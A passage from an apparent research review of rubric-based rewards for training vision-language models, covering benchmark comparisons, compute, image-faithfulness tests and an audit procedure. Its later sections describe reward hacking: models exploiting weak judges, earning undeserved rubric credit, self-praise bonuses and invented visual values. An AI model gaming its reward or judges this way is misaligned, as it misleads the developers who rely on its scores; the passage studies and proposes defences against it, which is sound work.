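But many of those updates rewarded things that had little to do with solving the problem. Within a group, naming the right principle had a correlation of only 0.26 with correctness for Molmo 2 and 0.42 for Gemma 4. Giving the right unit had a slightly weaker correlation. During Molmo 2's training, the share of well-formatted responses that named the right principle rose from 80% to 90%, and the share that gave the right unit rose from 70% to 86%. The correctness score for well-formatted responses stayed at about 0.06 out of 1.

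Sound reasoning was more closely related to correctness, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.72. But one judge call produced all the scores for each response, so the judge's overall impression may have inflated these correlations. Adding the reasoning score did not raise accuracy above answer-only training either.

This is a weak test of V-Rubrics, because the four-part rubric was the same for every problem and contained no facts about the images. A model can name Ohm's law without reading the resistance in a circuit diagram. A rubric item that included the resistance would be much closer to what the model needs for the answer. The study is still a useful warning that updating on more groups does not help if the rubric items reward things that are easy to do. RuCL's fixed items, when equally weighted, also added little to answer-only training.

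Evidence from other settings is more favourable to rubric rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) found that adding a rubric reward improved on ordinary GRPO at every weight tested. Accuracy peaked at a rubric weight of 0.5 and declined at higher weights, where the answer counted for less. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), a study of text-only logic problems, rewarding only the answer made models worse at inferring explanations than they were before training. Giving 20% of the weight to the reasoning steps recovered the loss.

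*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), from the same group as RLR3, compared two ways of selecting training pairs for direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one of two responses. Selecting pairs by rubric raised a vision-language model's average over three benchmarks from 81.14 to 82.69, while selecting them by outcome lowered it to 75.82. The drop suggests that pairs chosen only by their answers can be poor training data, but the result is only weak evidence about GRPO, which is a different training method.

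### Which tasks gain

Seven benchmarks appear in both the V-Rubrics and RLR3 comparisons. The table shows how many points rubric rewards gained or lost relative to answer-only training.

| Benchmark | V-Rubrics | RLR3, ViRL39K | RLR3, OpenMMR | RLR3, DeepVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | +2.2 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +3.3 |
| WeMath | +1.4 | +2.1 | +7.0 | +0.7 |
| MMMU-Pro | +2.4 | +2.3 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
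| MathVista | +0.2 | +1.4 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| DynaMath | +1.2 | +4.3 | −0.7 | −3.6 |
| MathVerse | −2.8 | +4.5 | +1.4 | +5.7 |
| CharXiv, reasoning | −0.4 | −1.0 | +4.3 | +0.6 |

Scores on MathVision, WeMath and MMMU-Pro improved in all four comparisons, which is the most consistent pattern in the evidence so far. These benchmarks contain mathematics or academic questions that usually take several steps, which fits the idea that rubrics help by rewarding intermediate work.

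The other results are mixed. The two papers scored some benchmarks differently. For example, V-Rubrics used the vision-only version of MathVerse and counted a DynaMath question as correct only if the model solved every variant of it. These differences may explain some of the disagreement, but they can't explain why RLR3's effect on DynaMath ranged from +4.3 to −3.6 points depending on the training set.

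RLR3's average effect was close to zero on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, even though a rubric can check each value that the model reads. On DocVQA, which tests document reading, the effect was only 0.3 points. The answer-only models already scored over 90% on both, so there was little room to improve. Many of the questions also ask for a value that appears in the image, and an outcome reward already checks whether the model read it correctly. The harder reasoning questions in CharXiv leave more room for improvement, but the results there are mixed.

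Counting does not fit this explanation. The final answer to a counting question also directly checks perception, yet RLR3 beat answer-only training on CountBenchQA by 5.9, 0.6 and 4.3 points across the three training sets. This is partly because answer-only training on two of those sets made the model slightly worse at counting. RuCL's largest gain was also on a counting benchmark. Rubric items that require the model to identify the objects may lead it to count more carefully, but neither paper tests this.

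Rubric rewards show little sign of improving performance on general visual questions. In V-Rubrics, they lowered the MMBench score by 0.4 points. In RLR3, their average effects on RealWorldQA and MMStar, two other general benchmarks, were −0.4 and −0.1. These differences are too small to show harm, but they suggest that rubrics are most useful for problems with several steps.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

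Both runs should start from the same model and use the same questions, and researchers should report the model's scores before fine-tuning. They should also check whether the method for choosing questions favours either reward. Keeping many questions that the model never answers correctly helps a reward with partial credit, while discarding questions that it always answers correctly helps answer-only training.

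Batch size, mini-batch size, learning rate and number of updates should match too. The comparison can still be unfair if the shared settings suit one reward better. A stronger design would tune both methods with the same number of trial runs and choose the settings and checkpoints using questions that are not in the final test.

Comparisons also need to control for the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the judge affected the trained model even when the rubric stayed the same. If two rubric methods use different judges, differences in their results may therefore come partly from the judges. A rubric method and its answer-only baseline should at least share the same final-answer check, and the final test should use a judge that neither run has trained against.

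*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used such control to compare judges on text. It kept the model, data, rollouts, optimiser, reward formula and evaluator fixed, and tested every run at step 800. Its 95% intervals for the final scores, calculated by repeated resampling, cover one source of chance, but training with a different random seed could still produce a different model.

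How many runs a comparison needs depends on how much they vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ at the 5% level, when scores vary between runs with a standard deviation $s$, researchers need roughly

$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each method. If the standard deviation were 2.5 points, as for Gemma 4 in the physics study, a gain of 1.8 points would take about 30 runs. If it were only 0.5 points, two or three would probably be enough for that gain, but the 0.30-point gain from separate items and prefixes would still take about 44. Tian and colleagues do not report the variation between runs, so we can't tell which case is closer to theirs.

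The two methods also use different information, and this difference is harder to remove. The rubric items in V-Rubrics contain facts that Gemini-3-Pro, a much stronger model, read from the images, while answer-only training uses only the reference answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge rather than from how the rubric delivers it. To test this, researchers could have Gemini-3-Pro write full solutions to the same questions, fine-tune a model on them, and then apply answer-only GRPO. Training without the visual items would also show whether those items cause the gain.

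Lilienthal and colleagues also tested a reward for attending to the non-blank parts of an image, and their results show why such controls matter. Adding the reward raised Molmo 2's score from 10.7% to 11.5%. But when they rewarded attention to random regions instead, the score was between 11.4% and 12.1%, so rewarding attention to the right regions had not caused the improvement.

### Equal data or equal compute

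V-Rubrics and RLR3 gave rubric and answer-only training the same number of rollouts, but the rubric runs also used compute for judging. No comparison of the two methods for vision-language models seems to have matched their total compute.

A rough estimate for V-Rubrics suggests that this could matter a lot. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. Writing a rollout, computing its probabilities under the current and reference models, and training on it therefore take about 12 operations per parameter, or 96 billion per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. The judge has 22 billion active parameters and reads the response about seven times, once per rubric item, which adds another 308 billion operations per response token.

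Judging could therefore require about three times as much arithmetic as everything else. If the software processes each response once and reuses the result for every item, judging would require less than half as much arithmetic as everything else. The estimate leaves out the images, the text of the items and anything the judge writes, and running time also depends on the hardware.

Without such reuse, the same arithmetic would give answer-only training about 50 rollouts per question instead of 12. For a question the model answers correctly 5% of the time, the chance of at least one correct rollout would rise from 46% to 92%. Extra rollouts could provide a training signal on many of the hard questions where partial credit is supposed to help most. They would not help on questions the model never solves, and answer-only training would still reward a correct answer based on a misreading.

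Reducing the compute spent on judging would narrow the gap. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained a text model by selecting the most informative rubric items for each response. The model's average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric, with half as many items judged. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates errors from inexpensive judges, and compares the cost of different judges with the scores of the models they train in three professional fields. A similar comparison of accuracy and total cost, with answer-only training at several rollout counts as the baseline, would show whether a rubric is the best use of the extra compute.

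## Testing whether the trained model is more faithful to the image

Rubric training could make a model's final answers more accurate without making what it writes about images more accurate. Tian and colleagues designed V-Rubrics to improve visual faithfulness, but their ten benchmark families all score final answers. Such a test would count rollout B from the chart question as a success, as an outcome reward would, because it reaches 25% despite misreading the bars as 60 and 75.

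Tian and colleagues mention five tools for measuring false claims about images (CHAIR, POPE, HallusionBench, AMBER and FaithScore), but the August 2026 version of their paper gives no scores on any of them. It compares the answer-only and rubric-trained models' responses to two questions. On the first, the answer-only model counts the people in a picture correctly but then infers birth years from ages without support. On the second, the answer-only model misreads a location on a graph, while the rubric-trained model traces the visible segments before it answers. Only the graph example involves a misreading, and two chosen examples can't show how often either model makes one.

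### Does the reasoning support the answer?

Jia and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring faithfulness in their tests of AutoRubric. They report standard accuracy, which is the share of questions with a correct final answer, and strict accuracy, which also requires a judge to find that the answer matches the conclusion of the written reasoning. In one response the judge flagged, the model VL-Rethinker measured a line against a ruler, concluded that it was about 5 cm long, and then answered 4.

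The table shows averages over five benchmarks. The last column, calculated from those averages, is the share of correct answers that failed the match.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Strict accuracy | Correct answers with mismatched reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 49.04% | 45.24% | 7.7% |
| MM-Eureka | 50.57% | 47.83% | 5.4% |
| Perception-R1 | 51.24% | 50.09% | 2.2% |
| NoisyRollout | 52.39% | 50.66% | 3.3% |
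| VL-Rethinker | 54.15% | 49.22% | 9.1% |
| Answer-only training | 53.75% | 47.06% | 12.4% |
| Answer and a judge with general criteria | 53.11% | 49.43% | 6.9% |
| AutoRubric | 55.26% | 53.24% | 3.7% |

The last three rows are the most informative because Jia and colleagues trained those models themselves and changed only the reward. Answer-only training raised standard accuracy by 4.7 points over the untrained model but strict accuracy by only 1.8. The other 2.9 points came from correct answers that the model's reasoning did not support.

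AutoRubric beat answer-only training by 1.5 points in standard accuracy and 6.2 in strict accuracy. Compared with answer-only training, a judge that scored the reasoning without problem-specific items raised strict accuracy by 2.4 points but slightly lowered standard accuracy. The problem-specific items therefore account for more than half of the gain in strict accuracy and all of the gain in standard accuracy. When Jia and colleagues used rubrics for only 20% of the training questions, both measures still improved, and higher coverage improved them further.

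The gain in standard accuracy also appeared in other runs, at 2.0 points in a longer run on the full dataset, 0.6 points with a tenth of the data, and 1.3 points with Geometry3K as the training set. With a tenth of the data, AutoRubric scored 53.4%, about the same as answer-only training with all of it (53.3%).

The published models in the table used different training data, so comparisons with them are less reliable. Perception-R1, which adds a reward for stating facts about the diagram, and NoisyRollout, which relies on data augmentation, both have lower mismatch rates than AutoRubric. MM-Eureka, trained with rule-based rewards, has fewer mismatches than the untrained model, so rule-based rewards do not always increase mismatches.

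Jia and colleagues checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand. The judge found over 85% of the real mismatches, and over 90% of those it reported were real. These errors are too small to explain the drop from 12.4% to 3.7%, unless the judge misses far more mismatches in AutoRubric's responses than in the others.

In a broader check of reasoning quality, GPT-4o scored 100 responses to MathVision questions from each model at several points between training steps 160 and 280. It looked for unexplained changes of answer, calculation errors and steps that do not follow. AutoRubric's scores were higher and rose gradually, while those of the answer-only model stayed flat or fell slightly. Mismatches between reasoning and answer stayed at around 10% for AutoRubric but were above 20% and rising for answer-only training.

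These are good results for the consistency of the reasoning, but neither check compares the reasoning with the image, so both would miss rollout B's misreadings. A model could improve its strict accuracy by inventing readings to suit an answer. If it picked 25% from a list of options and then wrote that the bars showed 60 and 75, the judge would find no mismatch.

### Tests that involve the image

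Several kinds of test come closer to measuring faithfulness, and each misses something different:

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about objects, as in POPE | A tendency to say that absent objects are present | False claims in longer reasoning, misread values |
| Counting invented objects in captions, as in CHAIR | Objects in the caption that are not in the image | Misread values, objects outside a fixed list |
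| Checking each claim against the image, as in FaithScore | False statements, including those no rubric item names | Omissions, errors by the checking model |
| Removing the image | Answers that do not depend on the image | Misreadings when the image is present |
| Altering the image | Readings that do not change when the image does | Invented details about unaltered parts |
| Human review | Misreadings, inventions and omissions | Rare errors, because people can read only a small sample |

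Checking each claim would catch rollout E, which read both bars correctly but invented a fall in revenue in 2022. But a response that gives only "25%" makes no claim about the bars for the check to test. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) identifies this gap in tests of long text answers, which score what a model includes but not what it should have included. It combines checks on the claims with a rubric of key points for each question. A test for images could combine a claim check with the existing rubric items in the same way.

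Most published results on false visual claims concern judges. In *Rationale Matters* (2026), a reward model that writes its own rubrics chose the better response in 93.1% of the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, compared with 85.7% for an earlier reward model. This suggests that rubrics can help a judge recognise invented details, but it does not show that a model trained with that judge would invent fewer.

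There is little evidence on whether trained models are more faithful to the image. The best comes from the human review by Xiao and colleagues, but it compared Perception-R1 with the untrained model, not with one trained on answers alone. The perception reward that Wu and colleagues tested did not improve scores on HallusionBench.

### Removing or altering the image

Ye and colleagues show that removing the image can be an informative test when the question cannot be answered without it. When they replaced the test images of their generated plots with gray canvases, the trained model's accuracy fell to exactly zero at every checkpoint they tested. They also compared training with real images to training with gray canvases, and after 30 steps the gap in improvement was 36 percentage points on plots with 20 labelled points (95% interval 27.5 to 44.5).

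On ordinary benchmarks, by contrast, models can improve without seeing the training images, as the gray-canvas runs on Geometry3K showed. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same with Qwen2.5-VL and blank images. A gain on a visual benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model reads images better, unless researchers also run a control without the real training images.

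A model can also produce convincing visual evidence without seeing an image. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) found that a model trained with DAPO, when given a blank image or no image, often reached the correct answer by inventing specific visual values. A judge that sees only text could accept such values if they happened to match the rubric.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) measured how often this happens on a benchmark scored with rubrics. It ran GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 522 visual tasks with and without the images or videos. The model scored 53.6% with them and 6.6% without. One question asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. Without the image, the model answered that the director was too far away, which satisfied the only rubric item. Without the images or videos, the model passed 67 of the 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but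 it passed only 4 all three times. Repeating each question is therefore a simple way to separate lucky guesses from answers that can be inferred from the text.

Neither Tian and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues report results with the images removed, though this test would be easy to add. If the rubric-trained model still beat the answer-only model by as much when gray canvases replaced the images, better reading of the images could not explain its advantage.

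Altering the image checks more directly what the model reads. For the chart question, researchers could redraw the 2024 bar at 60 instead of 50 and leave the text unchanged. A faithful model should now state 60 and give growth of 50%. A model that still gives 25% is relying on something other than the bars, perhaps because it saw the chart in training. This test works best for charts and diagrams that a program can redraw exactly.

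### Gaming the rubric

Another reason to test with something other than the training rubric is that the model may learn to satisfy the rubric's items, or the judge, without improving in the way the developers intended. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it is supposed to represent stays the same or falls. The detailed studies so far all use text-only models, so they show what could go wrong with images but not how often it does.

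Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the results. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the rubric items for which a response had newly earned credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

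| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Eventually, most of the new credit the weak judge gave was undeserved. On HealthBench, the model trained with it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving. In a separate comparison, AutoRubric's judge, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with the panel on 90% to 91% of verdicts, close to the strong judge's 92%. This is reassuring, but a judge that does well on medical and scientific text may not do as well on geometry.

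The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, a judge passed an item after finding only part of what it required. In the second, a judge gave credit for something the response never stated. For example, it might infer from "25%" that the model must have read the 2023 bar as 40. In the third, a judge accepted a claim that was related to the required one but different. The strong judge made about one seventh as many mistakes, split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

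A better judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. During training, responses grew longer and contained more incorrect claims.

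Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' content explains this. About 90% of the weight was on items that reward the presence of something, and only 9% on items that require something to be true or absent. They did not test this by changing the rubrics, so it remains a hypothesis. But most visual items in V-Rubrics also reward presence, and no one seems to have counted the invented details in AutoRubric's longer responses.

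Unlike these medical and scientific rubrics, V-Rubrics and AutoRubric base part of the reward on a check of the final answer, so a response that lists many plausible facts but gets the answer wrong loses that part. This protects less against false details that don't affect the answer, which are the main concern in a test of faithfulness.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) simulated judges' preferences by giving Qwen3-4B a bonus for a known feature unrelated to quality, such as certain words or praise for its own answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already more common in good responses. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training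 without a bonus raised it to 47.4. A visual equivalent might be a judge that favours responses with many exact chart values, which good responses often contain.

### Detecting and limiting it

Scoring with a second judge can reveal gaming that the training reward doesn't show. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored Qwen3-8B every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company. In the medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. If the training judge had simply scored too high by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

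To address this, they leave out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric items at each training step, using the same selection for every rollout in a group, so the model can't count on any one item being rewarded. For the 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out about half raised the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones. Smaller models gained between 0 and 5.3 points.

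Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the scientific questions, ordinary training had peaked at 67.5%, well above the 57.4% that dropout averaged late in training. Stopping near the peak would have helped more than dropout, provided the developers had a reliable second measure to identify the peak. POW3R, which puts more weight on the items that vary most, scored below ordinary training in a medical run. This result conflicts with the gains that Tyagi and colleagues found. It may mean that concentrating weight on a few items makes them easier to exploit.

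Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the prompt, have the model write responses, and measure how much less probable the same responses are without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to answer as though it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score was highest. For images, this signal would show whether the model had learned the rubric's content, but not whether that content was true.

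Developers can also repair defects in the rubrics before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) does this and presents it as a complement to measures such as dropout. In vision-language training, both the repair and any second judge would need the images, since a rubric item may itself describe the image wrongly.

### An audit procedure

An audit should compare the rubric-trained model with a model trained from the same starting point but rewarded only for its final answers, and include the starting model as a reference. It should use questions from outside the training data, including some where a model can misread the image and still reach the right answer.

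1. **Check the claims.** Reviewers who don't know which model wrote a response mark each statement about the image as true, false or impossible to decide, and note any necessary reading that is missing. It counts against the rubric-trained model if its correct answers contain false readings as often as the answer-only model's, or if it makes more false claims per response.
2. **Remove the image.** Researchers ask every question several times with the image and several times with a gray canvas. It counts against the rubric-trained model if its advantage in accuracy is as large without the image as with it.
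3. **Alter the image.** They change one relevant value and leave the question as it was. It counts against the rubric-trained model if it keeps the old value more often than the answer-only model does.
4. **Change the judge.** At regular checkpoints, the training judge scores responses against the rubric, and a judge from another model family scores them with the image and without the rubric. It counts against the model if the first score rises while the second stays flat or falls.
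5. **Compare lengths.** Researchers repeat the first comparison on responses of similar length. If the rubric-trained model includes more of the necessary readings only because it writes more, and its share of false claims is no lower, it has become more talkative and not more faithful.

The first step needs the most human work. In the annotations by Xiao and colleagues, about 40% of correct answers after answer-only training contained a perception error. If rubric training reduced that share to 30%, reviewers would need to check about 350 correct answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. At 60% accuracy, that requires roughly 600 questions.
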